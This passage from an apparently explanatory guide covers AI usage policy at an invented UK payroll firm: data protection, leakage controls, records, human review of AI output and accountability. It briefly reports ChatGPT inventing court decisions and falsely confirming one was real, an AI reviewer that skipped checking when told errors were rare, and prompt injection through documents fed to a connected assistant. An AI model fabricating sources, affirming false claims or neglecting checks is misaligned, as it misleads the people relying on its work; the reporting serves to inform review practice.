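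A controller needs a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as performing a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. Health data needs a further condition. Paying an employee's salary easily meets the test, but that doesn't automatically justify putting her payslip into a chatbot. For customers' payrolls, the customer must have the lawful basis and Brackwell may act only on the customer's instructions, so an agent may not enter payroll data into an AI tool just to answer faster.

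**Minimisation.** The ICO lets its staff use AI on personal, sensitive or confidential information only where it has given permission, and even then they may use only as much personal data as the purpose requires. For example, finding out why a pension deduction looks wrong requires the person's pay and pension rate, but not their address.

**Impact assessment.** A controller must assess the effect on people before any processing that is likely to put them at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. Because assessing every prompt is not feasible, Brackwell should do one assessment for each combination of tool and data and keep the result with the tool's approval record.

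**Processor contract.** A written contract must limit the processor to the controller's instructions and cover security, subcontractors and deletion. Brackwell also needs its customers' authorization before it brings in an AI vendor as a subcontractor. A private account has no such contract, which is enough reason to keep personal data out of it, even if the vendor doesn't train on it. A vendor abroad brings a further requirement, because the ICO treats sending personal data to a separate organization outside the UK, or making it accessible there, as a restricted transfer, according to Data Protection People's *AI and Data Protection for UK Businesses*.

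Small firms struggle to check all this. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO planned a resource to help them and public bodies assess off-the-shelf AI tools.

### Why removing the name is rarely enough

Helen Marsh, an invented employee of one of Brackwell's customers, complains that her pension deduction is too high. An agent wants to ask the company assistant why and first deletes the obvious identifiers.

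| Field | Payroll record | After deleting identifiers | Invented case with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | – | – |
| National Insurance number | QQ 12 34 56 C | – | – |
| Employer | Tarnside Dental (9 staff) | Tarnside Dental | – |
| Job | Practice manager | Practice manager | – |
| Start date | 3 February 2014 | 3 February 2014 | Over two years ago |
| Monthly pay | £4,310 | £4,310 | £3,000 |
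| Sick pay | 12 weeks, since May | 12 weeks, since May | 8 weeks |
| Pension deduction | £215.50 | £215.50 | £150 |

A dental practice with nine staff has one practice manager, and her name is probably on its website. Anyone who reads the third column could identify her in a minute and learn what she earns and that she has been seriously ill.

Even after the employer and the job are deleted, the start date and monthly pay together can single out nearly everyone. Suppose Brackwell's software pays 60,000 people whose start dates are spread evenly over 5,000 working days, so about 12 people share each date. If their monthly pay is spread over 3,000 different amounts, the chance that any of the other 11 earns exactly £4,310 is about 11 in 3,000, or 0.4%. Real salaries cluster, but even with only 300 common amounts the chance is about 4%. A stranger at the vendor couldn't turn the start date and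 pay into a name, but a colleague who knows when Helen started could.

The law still protects a company's personal data when whoever receives it can't identify the people it describes. Attackers scraped the details of over 5.6 million payment cards from the retailer DSG, but couldn't get the information that identified the cardholders. DSG argued that the details were therefore not personal data and that its security duty didn't apply. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the ICO's appeal. Brackwell can link any of its records to a person, so it has to safeguard them even if an AI vendor couldn't make that link.

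Pseudonymous data can be linked back to a person only by someone who holds the key, and it is still personal data. Anonymous data can't reasonably be linked back by anyone. The records from Brackwell's masked export are pseudonymous, so the matrix puts them in the confidential class rather than a lower one. The export should also drop the employer and exact start date, and should include sick pay only when the question is about sick pay.

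The last column of the table is safer still. The agent has noticed that the software deducts 5% of full pay while Helen is on sick pay, so she makes up an employee with the same problem, and nobody's data leaves the firm. This works well for common faults, but some are hard to diagnose because they depend on an unusual combination of details, such as two jobs, a rare tax code and a start in the middle of the month. Those details also make the record easy to recognize, so such cases belong with a colleague or in a tool approved for payroll records.

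### Where the matrix isn't enough

#### Harmless pieces that add up to a secret

Over six weeks, a Brackwell manager uses a private chatbot account to summarize Polish payroll tax rules, compare published office rents in Wrocław and improve a job advertisement for Polish-speaking support staff. The matrix allows each request because all of the information is public. But together the requests show that Brackwell is about to enter the Polish market, and the account stores them in order, with her explanations of what she needs and why.

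Search engines have long held similar trails, but a chatbot conversation usually includes more of the reasoning. The stringent FS-ISAC clause forbids entering information that could reveal strategy, but this doesn't help when the items reveal it only in combination. A project rule works better, such as the director of the Polish project telling everyone involved to use only company tools for it, even for public material. People outside the project can't follow a rule about a secret they don't know, but they are also unlikely to collect all the pieces.

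#### An assistant connected to the company's files

Suppose Brackwell connects its assistant to the shared drive, and an employee asks what team leaders earn. The assistant searches every file she has permission to open, finds a salary spreadsheet that someone left in a general folder in 2022, and copies the relevant rows into the model's input. She broke no rule by entering a harmless question, but the vendor has received restricted data and she has read it.

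A rule about what staff enter doesn't cover an assistant connected to shared folders, because whoever set a folder's permissions in effect decided what the assistant can read. The matrix should therefore apply to the connection itself. The connection needs an owner, who decides which folders the assistant can search. The ICO similarly says an AI tool should have an information asset owner where appropriate. Brackwell should start with folders that hold nothing above the confidential class and leave out personnel and payroll. Before switching the connection on, the owner can search the drive from an ordinary employee's account for words such as "salary" and "password" and fix any problems that turn up, which control 8.3 on access restriction would require anyway. A connected assistant is also exposed to prompt injection through documents that outsiders wrote.

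#### Output more sensitive than the input

A developer asks the coding tool to review a module for security flaws. The code is classed as confidential, which the matrix allows in this tool. The answer lists four flaws that an attacker could use to reach customers' payrolls and explains how to exploit each. Brackwell would class that list as restricted, but it is now in the history of a tool that isn't approved for restricted information.

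The ICO asks its staff to consider the classification of AI outputs as well as inputs. Brackwell could add that an output must be classified at least as high as its most sensitive input, and that whoever requested it must raise the classification if a colleague's report with the same content would be classified higher. Raising the classification does not remove the vendor's copy, so when a task is meant to find something sensitive, such as security flaws or the customers most likely to leave, staff should choose the tool based on how sensitive they expect the output to be.

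#### Translating a confidential contract

A hosting company in Leipzig sends Brackwell a draft contract in German under a non-disclosure agreement, and the buyer, who doesn't read German, wants to translate it. A public translation website would receive all eighteen pages, though many people don't think of such a site as AI or of translation as disclosure. Westhoeve recommends that employers allow public tools for translating general texts but forbid them for sensitive ones, which would rule out using one for this contract.

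Blanking out the company names wouldn't help much, since the agreement protects the prices and liability limits. The company assistant is a better option, but the buyer first has to check whether the agreement lets Brackwell use service providers who are bound to confidentiality, as she would before hiring a human translator. If it doesn't, she can email Leipzig for permission or ask a colleague who reads German. Under the matrix, the contract is confidential and the answer is "yes, unless a client's terms forbid it". Brackwell should extend that condition to suppliers' terms.

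### Software that enforces the rule

**Masking** (control 8.11) works best at the source, where it doesn't depend on a person remembering to do it. Brackwell's export reliably replaces the contents of fixed fields, but free-text notes are harder to mask. A program may recognize "Helen Marsh" but miss "the lady from the dentist's whose son is in hospital". The safest export leaves out notes altogether, though the AI tool then can't answer some questions.

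**Data leakage prevention** (control 8.12) software inspects outgoing text and files, then blocks, warns or logs. It can look for patterns, such as the two letters, six digits and final letter of a National Insurance number, as well as labels or copies of known documents. Demand for it is growing. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in attempted uploads.

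The main limitation of detection software is false alarms. Suppose Brackwell's staff paste text into websites 4,000 times a day, and 10 of those pastes contain restricted data. Software that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 9 justified alarms and about 40 false ones, so fewer than one in five would be real. If every alarm blocked the user, staff would soon look for a way around the software. Brackwell could block exact matches, such as whole payroll files, and show only a warning for weaker signs. The firm should replace these illustrative figures with its own after a month of logging without blocking.

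The software also misses Helen's pay when an agent describes it in their own words, and it misses anything that doesn't pass through it. Staff can write programs that send data directly to a model without opening a chatbot's website. NL Times (2026) reported in February that a professor in Eindhoven had been criticised for sending student data to OpenAI through a tool he had built himself. Logs are still useful after the event, and the municipality of Eindhoven found its own breach by checking outgoing traffic.

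**Deletion** (control 8.10) means removing information the organization no longer needs. A short retention period limits what a leak at the vendor can expose. Deletion is a much weaker remedy after an accident, as Eindhoven's unconfirmed request to OpenAI shows. An employee who uploads the wrong file may also do harm by deleting the conversation at once, because it may be the only evidence of what she sent. The steps listed in Jungco's *Public AI App Data Exposure* (2026) include verifying the exposure, containing the risk, preserving evidence, and assessing whether the firm must notify anyone. Staff should report the upload first and delete the conversation once the security manager has a copy. They should report quickly because a controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a reportable breach, and Brackwell must tell affected customers without undue delay so that they can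 do so.

### Prompts as records

Control 8.10 is a reason to delete conversations, but control 5.33, which requires an organization to protect its records from loss and destruction, is a reason to keep them. This conflict affects public bodies most. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that when staff at a public authority use AI for work, both the prompts and the output fall under the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. An output that contains errors is not exempt from release, although the authority should explain any doubts about its accuracy to the requester.

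Dutch officials are in a similar position. Their conversations with ChatGPT or Copilot can become public under the country's open government act, and deleting them can have legal consequences, according to *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026). Hartholt adds that existing laws largely cover the matter but that government organizations still lack practical guidelines.

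The British act doesn't apply directly to Brackwell, a private company, but it does cover information that others hold on a public authority's behalf. If a state school uses Brackwell's software, the act may cover support chats about the school's payroll. People can also ask for copies of their own personal data, whoever holds it, so Helen can request a stored chat about her pension. Illingworth suggests asking, before pasting anything, whether you would want it to come up in an internal audit.

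The ICO tells authorities to move official information out of the AI tool into a proper records system with set retention periods. Brackwell can do the same by having agents copy the question and answer into the case file whenever they rely on an AI answer to settle a case. The firm keeps the case file as long as its other support records. The assistant then automatically deletes conversations after the shortest period its settings and the firm's promises allow, unless a dispute or an information request requires Brackwell to keep them.

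Storing no prompts or answers, as Argonne did, removes the conflict, but investigators then can't see what users entered. The laboratory logged who used Argo, when, and how long each prompt and answer was. Users could still download their own transcripts, so some of the text the system didn't keep may have ended up on laptops.

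## Checking AI output before it is used

When a Brackwell agent settles a case with an AI answer, she copies it into the case file, and colleagues will then treat it as fact. The rules on what she may enter into an AI tool help prevent customers' payslips from going to the wrong vendor, but they don't make the answer correct. Somebody has to compare the answer with the payroll record before it goes out.

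### What counts as an output check

An output check is a person's review of a particular AI output before anyone relies on it. Tool validation happens earlier and covers the tool as a whole. Brackwell learned from its 60 scripted calls roughly how often the call-notes feature gets an amount wrong, but an agent can't tell from that rate whether the note on her screen contains an error.

Approval is the authority to release something, and it is separate from checking. The head of support might approve a letter offering a customer £400 in compensation without knowing whether the AI tool added up the underpayment correctly. An agent who has checked every figure in the letter may have no authority to send it. Disclosure means telling readers that AI had a part in the work, which does not correct any errors in it.

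People do confuse approval with checking. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the decisions. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca's signature approved the filing, and Schwartz's question felt like a check, but nobody had found and read the decisions.

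In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the country's employment department for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the fee, and that the corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but did not attribute the errors to the tool. Disclosing the tool in the first version would have been more honest but would not have fixed the references. Anyone who tried to open each one would have found that some didn't exist.

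### Why accuracy belongs in a security policy

A security manager might reasonably say that checking whether a letter is right is not her job. It is quality control, which firms did long before they had an ISMS, and ISO has a separate standard for it, ISO 9001. Security people often use "integrity" to mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. On that reading, a letter with the wrong pension figure keeps its integrity as long as the system stores it exactly as the agent sent it. If every mistake were a security failure, the ISMS would have to cover errors throughout the company, including spelling mistakes in brochures.

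ISO defines integrity more broadly, since information can lose its accuracy or completeness without any attacker. Brackwell's risk assessment has to cover integrity, and the scope of its ISMS includes customer support, so explanations of payroll deductions are covered. A wrong explanation can lead an employer to pay its staff the wrong amount. Errors can also cause ordinary security incidents. FS-ISAC gives the example of inaccurate instructions to IT administrators, which may lead to data loss.

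The objection still holds for the brochure. Scope and the risk acceptance limit keep the ISMS from covering everything, so the security manager can leave tone, style and slogans to the people who already look after them. The usage policy is the sensible place for the rule on information that customers pay Brackwell to get right, because the agent already consults it to see which tool she may use.

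Under Brackwell's existing control B1, agents compare AI-drafted explanations with the customer's figures. The control doesn't specify how, and the evidence on human checking suggests that it should.

### How well people catch AI errors

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and experience made no detectable difference. Participants who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds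 on average, while those who accepted it took 97.

If one in ten AI-written assertions is wrong and a reviewer performs like these programmers, then out of 100 assertions she accepts about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7% of the assertions she accepts (5 of 72) are wrong, down from 10% before the review. She also rejects 23 correct assertions. A review like this takes a lot of time for a small improvement.

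The programmers did no better when the assertion came with a plain-English explanation. With incomplete explanations, they were less accurate than with complete ones and more confident than with none. An AI tool's explanation of its answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but the experiment tested the readers rather than the models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but whether the remaining mistakes are easier to see is an open question.

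Experts also defer to AI outside programming. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI system's. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A firm would probably choose people with these traits to review AI output.

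An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The wrong suggestions were simulated and frequent, so the exact figures don't carry over to a real tool.

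Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that checking cut significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason for the difference is that a clinician who took part in the conversation knows what was said, while the programmers had to work out the right answer from the code, and many accepted the assertion as correct. But reviewers who were present can still miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, cites a vendor's finding that unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that comparison, and some of the automated reviewer's findings may not have been errors.

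Motivation also affects how well people check AI output. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people answered questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped saying "I don't know". When nothing depended on their answers, they got fewer right than people without AI and were more confident in them. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, participants overrode the AI more often, so they were at least partly able to judge the advice.

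AI errors have become rare in some kinds of work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write short briefs with financial figures from three companies' official filings. It made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts the error rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. Few tasks in a support team have such clean sources. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a support agent who has read 200 correct drafts in a row is less likely to notice an error in the next one.

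### How strict the rule should be

The ICO asks its staff to ensure that a person reviews every AI output, unless its Data, AI and Automation Board agrees otherwise based on the risks. The board may accept less review where the impact is low, or where staff have documented and adopted other safeguards. Reviewers are to make sure the output is accurate and amend it where necessary.

The experiments count heavily against a rule that simply tells staff to use their judgement. The permissive version of the FS-ISAC template comes close to such a rule, since it "strongly encourages" employees to verify output and suggests looking elsewhere if a result seems suspect. People who check only when an answer seems suspect will miss plausible mistakes, which are the kind a language model typically makes. In a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud, and those who relied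 on intuition were wrong in 7 cases out of 12. A rule to use judgement also gives a manager no specific requirement to cite when an agent has checked nothing.

At the other extreme, a firm could require review of all AI output without exception, as the stringent FS-ISAC version does. That rule is clear, but it treats a developer who asks for ten possible names for an internal tool the same as an agent explaining a tax deduction. Staff would break it several times a day with no harm done, and would soon take it less seriously when harm was possible. Review also takes time. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 204 software practitioners in 38 countries, found that the effort of validating output was among the main challenges.

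The ICO's version is better than either because anyone who wants to skip a review has to justify it. For a firm like Brackwell, though, sending every exception to a board is slow for trivial uses, and an employee who skims a draft for ten seconds can claim to have reviewed it. Brackwell can fix the delay by deciding common exceptions in advance, based on what happens if the output is wrong, and fix the cursory reviews by specifying what a reviewer has to do.

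### Checks graded by consequence

| What happens to the output | Example at Brackwell | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user reads it | List of ideas, summary of a long email thread | None |
| Other people rely on its facts | Case note, reply about a deduction | The user compares each fact with its source |
| A client acts on it as advice | Letter on how to correct a year of underpaid pensions | Source check, then a second qualified reader |
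| It runs as software | Change to the holiday-pay calculation | Tests with known results, security testing and code review |

The level of checking depends on how people use the output. A buyer's AI summary of a supplier contract needs no check if it is only for her own reference, but the notice period needs one before she copies it into the contract register.

A "qualified" second reader is someone who could have done the work without AI. She needs the client's question and records as well as the draft, or she can judge only whether it reads well. It also makes sense for her to work out the main figure before she reads the draft, since the teachers and radiologists in the experiments saw the wrong answer first. When advice would normally come from a lawyer or accountant, the ICO tells staff to get it from that professional, who may use AI as an aid if the work is validated before it is shared.

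Brackwell could write the rule like this:

> Check anything an AI tool produced before you send, file, publish or act on it. Read the original question or record first, then the output. Compare every name, amount, date, quotation and rule with the record or official source it comes from, and open every source the output cites. Look for anything the output leaves out. Asking an AI tool whether the output is right does not count as a check. Delete whatever you cannot confirm. If the output advises a client, a colleague who could have written it without AI must also check it. Note in the case file what you compared the output with, what you changed, your name and the date. You do not need to check notes that only you will use, until you pass them on or base a decision on them.

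A typical record would be "Compared with September payslip and scheme rules. Changed employer rate from 5% to 3%. R. Amin, 12 October." An auditor can look at it later, and keeping it may improve the check itself. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites research from 2000 which found that people over-rely less on automated recommendations when someone holds them accountable for accuracy.

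Reviewers are told to look for omissions because these are the hardest errors to see. *For the record* points out that, for a clinician, recognizing what is missing from a note is harder than correcting what is there. Similarly, a support agent who rereads the customer's email before checking the drafted reply is more likely to notice that the reply answers only one of the customer's two questions.

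#### AI as an extra checker

AI reviewers can miss omissions too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several leading models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers in which Litvak had planted 100 errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. The test didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much time a person would waste on them.

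A second model can therefore be useful as an extra reader before the human check, particularly if it comes from a different vendor, since different models miss only some of the same errors. But its instructions affect how carefully it checks. Lijo had a Claude model check AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, because in most cases the reviewer looked nothing up. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. A firm that sets up an AI reviewer should not tell it that the drafts are usually right.

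#### Software

Control 8.28 requires an organization to apply secure coding principles, and control 8.29 requires security testing during development. Both apply regardless of who or what wrote the code, so Brackwell's existing rules already cover AI-written code, though they may need tightening. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Those models are now out of date, and the current rate may be lower.

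Reviewers don't reliably catch security weaknesses in AI-generated code. AI agents now submit security fixes to open-source projects, where people decide whether to merge them. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), these fixes often repeat the same few weaknesses, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command. Reviewers often merged fixes with these weaknesses but rejected others for minor issues. Brackwell could give its reviewers a short list of the weaknesses and run a security scanner before a person reads the code, so that reviewers can focus on what a scanner can't judge.

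Tests need care when the same tool writes them and the code, because a misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose a developer is changing how Brackwell's software calculates holiday. The UK legal minimum is 5.6 weeks a year, so someone who works three days a week should get 16.8 days. The developer writes that number into a test before asking the coding tool for anything. If the tool's code gives 28 days, the test fails.

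Human review may become the bottleneck. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of whom compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" requiring constant validation. They also cite research on AI producing code faster than people can review it. A company can hire reviewers, accept less AI code or automate more of the testing. Keeping the review rule while reviewers skim is the worst option, because the company believes it has a control that it doesn't have.

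### Two thousand replies a day

Suppose Brackwell's assistant drafts 2,000 customer replies a day. At one minute each, reading them all takes just over 33 hours, which is 57 minutes a day for each of the 35 agents, or the work of nearly five full-time people. At two minutes each, about the time the programmers took to catch a wrong assertion, it takes 67 hours. Writing the replies by hand at five minutes each would take 167 hours, so full review still saves a lot of time.

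Evidence from healthcare, where doctors already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, is a reason to be cautious about that saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations and reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Payroll questions are more repetitive than medical ones, but Brackwell should time the whole job, including corrections, before it counts any hours as saved.

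Sampling takes much less time. A senior agent who checks 5% of the replies, or 100 a day, at two minutes each needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 2% of the drafts, or 40 a day, contain an error that matters, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see, full review stops 20 errors and lets 20 through. The sample would contain about two of the 40 errors, so even a reviewer who caught both would let about 38 through.

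Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop errors but a good way to learn about them. If three replies in one week's sample quote last year's sick-pay rate, the head of support can correct the document the assistant took it from, so that later replies give the current rate.

Checking some replies in full and sampling the rest makes better use of the hours. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 replies state an amount, a deadline or a tax rule, and the other 1,500 explain things like resetting a password. At two minutes per reply, agents can check all 500 in about 17 hours and a sample of 75 others in 2.5 hours. The total is about 19 hours, compared with 33 hours for a one-minute skim of everything. A simple filter can pick out replies that contain numbers, dates or tax terms. It will miss a reply such as "You don't need to report her sick leave", so whoever reads the sample should look for wrong advice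 that doesn't contain a number.

Typing a 15-second record of each check would take more than 8 hours for 2,000 replies. For bulk replies, Brackwell could let the agent click a "checked" button that stores her name and the time, and ask for a written note only if she changed a fact.

**When to stop checking everything.** If a full check catches every error, it is worthwhile when the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. Lijo uses this to set the break-even point in his experiment. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the break-even rate doubles. Suppose a missed error in a routine reply takes 20 minutes to handle because the customer writes back. A two-minute check is then worthwhile only if more than 2 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 20%, of the drafts are wrong. For a wrong tax figure that takes ten hours to correct, the same check is worthwhile above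 2 ÷ (0.5 × 600), or about 0.7%.

If a firm carefully checks a number of replies and finds no errors, it can be 95% sure that the error rate is below roughly three divided by that number. About 450 error-free checks would be enough to show a rate below 0.7%. With 500 such replies a day, Brackwell could do this in a day, provided that the reviewers open the records. A clean result proves little if reviewers miss half the errors. The firm needs to repeat the checks if the model or the kind of question changes.

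In Lijo's model, overestimating a tool's accuracy also loses more time than underestimating it. Believing that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses nearly five times as much time as believing that they are ten times more common. The model counts only minutes, so it leaves out harm such as an employee being unable to pay her rent because her employer followed a wrong reply. The director of customer operations, as risk owner, may well keep the full check on tax and pay even if the calculation would justify dropping it. If she does allow sampling, she should record the reason, the safeguards and the error rate at which full review resumes.

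### Intellectual property

Control 5.32 requires an organization to have procedures to protect intellectual property rights, including other people's. An AI tool can produce text, images or code that closely resemble someone else's work, and the user may never have seen the original. The ICO tells its staff to check AI-generated content for infringement before publishing it and to ask the legal team if in doubt.

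That rule is hard to follow without help, since nobody can compare a picture with every picture ever made. Brackwell can set realistic steps for its marketing staff, who avoid asking a tool to imitate a named artist or brand, run an image search on any picture that will appear in public, and search the web for a few distinctive sentences from long texts. These steps catch obvious copies but not a paraphrase of an obscure article, so a firm with a lot to lose should have a lawyer review major publications. None of this is worth doing for an internal email.

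AI-generated code needs a separate licence check. Some open-source licences require anyone who builds on the code to publish their own code under the same terms, which a firm that sells software usually can't accept. FS-ISAC notes that coding tools learned from open-source code and that firms need to verify that the output fits the licences they allow. A licence scanner, which compares code with known open-source projects, can do most of this check. According to the 2023 template, a firm also typically can't treat AI output as its own property. This depends on the country and on how much a person contributed, so Brackwell should consult a lawyer before relying on an AI-generated logo that a competitor might copy.

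### Telling people that AI was used

The ICO says staff needn't disclose that AI helped to draft, summarize or structure a text if they have substantially edited or thoroughly reviewed it. They should mark content that is wholly or substantially AI-generated, such as an image of a person. When nobody can check a chatbot's answers during operation, every answer should carry a note that AI generated it.

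Article 50 of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Whoever publishes such text must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An organization that uses this exception needs to be able to show that the review took place.

The exception for reviewed work is sensible, because a note on every email AI has rephrased would soon mean nothing. But a review isn't enough for readers who expect a person's own judgement. FS-ISAC's template describes a manager who is short of time and has AI write an employee's appraisal. The employee files a complaint, which FS-ISAC expects to succeed because no human wrote the appraisal, so correct facts wouldn't have helped. For appraisals, references and replies to complaints about staff, Brackwell could let managers use AI to tidy the wording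 of their own notes but not to form the opinion.

Labels inside the company have a different purpose, and they can backfire. The Greek teachers were less willing to correct a harsh grade when it was labelled as AI-generated, so a colleague who sees that label on a case note may trust the note more. That is one experiment in one profession, but a better label takes no more effort. Brackwell's case system could mark each note either "AI draft, not checked" or "Checked by" with a name, so the next agent knows whether she still has to open the payslip.

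## Who answers for AI-assisted work

The label "Checked by R. Amin" on a Brackwell case note identifies the person who compared the note with the payslip. If the note is wrong, her manager will go to her first, often rightly. But she may have had no time to check it, nothing to check it against or no say in which tool wrote it. A policy has to specify in advance who answers in such cases, and few do. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 papers and lists accountability among the governance problems that generative AI has left open.

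### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result. If Brackwell's head of support asks a colleague to write instructions for correcting a year of underpaid pensions, the colleague is responsible for writing them, but the head of support is still accountable for what customers receive. According to a paraphrase by The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, the guidance on control 5.2 lets people with security responsibilities delegate tasks, but they remain accountable and should confirm that others did the work properly.

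An employee who delegates a task to a colleague remains accountable for it, though the colleague can take on responsibility for doing it. An AI tool can't take on that responsibility, so an employee who has an AI assistant draft instructions remains both responsible and accountable for them.

Legal liability, meaning whom a court or regulator can order to pay or can punish, is a separate matter, and an internal policy can't change it for outsiders. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. The tribunal did not decide which of the airline's managers should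 have answered for the chatbot.

Employees can be personally liable too. The ICO warns its staff that improper use of AI may expose them to civil or criminal liability. UK law, for example, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the controller's consent. An honest mistake at work rarely leads to personal liability, and the employer usually bears the legal consequences.

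### When the user should answer

AI policies commonly make the user accountable for the output. This rule assumes that the user chose the tool, could have checked the result and had the authority to release it. All three are true of a Brackwell buyer who chooses to have the assistant summarize a supplier contract, has the contract open on her other screen, and enters the notice period in the register. If the notice period is wrong, she can't blame the assistant. The rule is easy to remember, and people check more carefully when they know they will answer for the result.

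A rule that all employees answer for their AI-assisted work can make them answer for decisions other people made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

#### A tool that management imposed

None of Brackwell's 35 support agents chose the call-notes feature, but that alone doesn't excuse a wrong note. An agent who has just taken the call knows what the customer said and can correct the note.

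The head of support, who owns the tool, answers for whether it is good enough for the job. If it regularly confuses "fifteen" and "fifty", she has to get it fixed or withdraw it, because support agents can't do either.

Team leaders are responsible for giving agents enough time to check their call notes. At 12 calls a day and two minutes per note, each agent needs 24 minutes a day for checking. A team leader who sets targets that leave no time for this has in effect decided that nobody will check the notes. An agent without enough time should tell the team leader, who from then on answers for the unchecked notes.

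#### An output no user could check

The vendor deletes the audio of Brackwell's calls, so a colleague who opens a case a week later can't check the note against the recording, but she can reasonably rely on a note marked as checked. The agent who took the call is responsible for that check, and the head of support is responsible for the decision to delete the audio.

Some AI outputs can't be checked individually. Suppose Brackwell's sales team buys a tool that estimates how likely each customer is to leave, and it scores Tarnside Dental at 70%. The account manager offers a discount. Whether or not Tarnside stays, she can't tell whether 70% was right, because three in ten customers with that score should stay even without a discount. The tool's owner can test the scores in bulk. Of 100 customers who scored about 70% last year and got no special offer, roughly 70 should have left. If only 30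 did, the scores are far too high, and the owner answers for letting staff use them. The account manager answers for her own decisions, such as whether the discount was within her limit.

#### An automated reply that nobody saw

Suppose Brackwell's director of customer operations lets agents check only a sample of routine replies. Agents then check 575 of the 2,000 replies a day, and the other 1,425 go out unread. One of the unread replies wrongly tells an employer that she needn't report a case of sick leave.

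No user released that reply, so nobody is responsible for it under the user rule. The director answers for the decision to send replies unread, because she accepted the risk as its owner. The head of support answers for whether the filter and the sampling worked as she had described them to the director. The support agent on shift answers for neither, and the case system shouldn't print her name under a reply she never read.

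Moving accountability to managers could give users an excuse to stop checking. This is a fair worry, but two people can answer for the same mistake. If an agent skips a check she had time for, and the tool is also known to be unreliable, she answers for the missing check and the tool's owner answers for the tool. Brackwell's rule could read:

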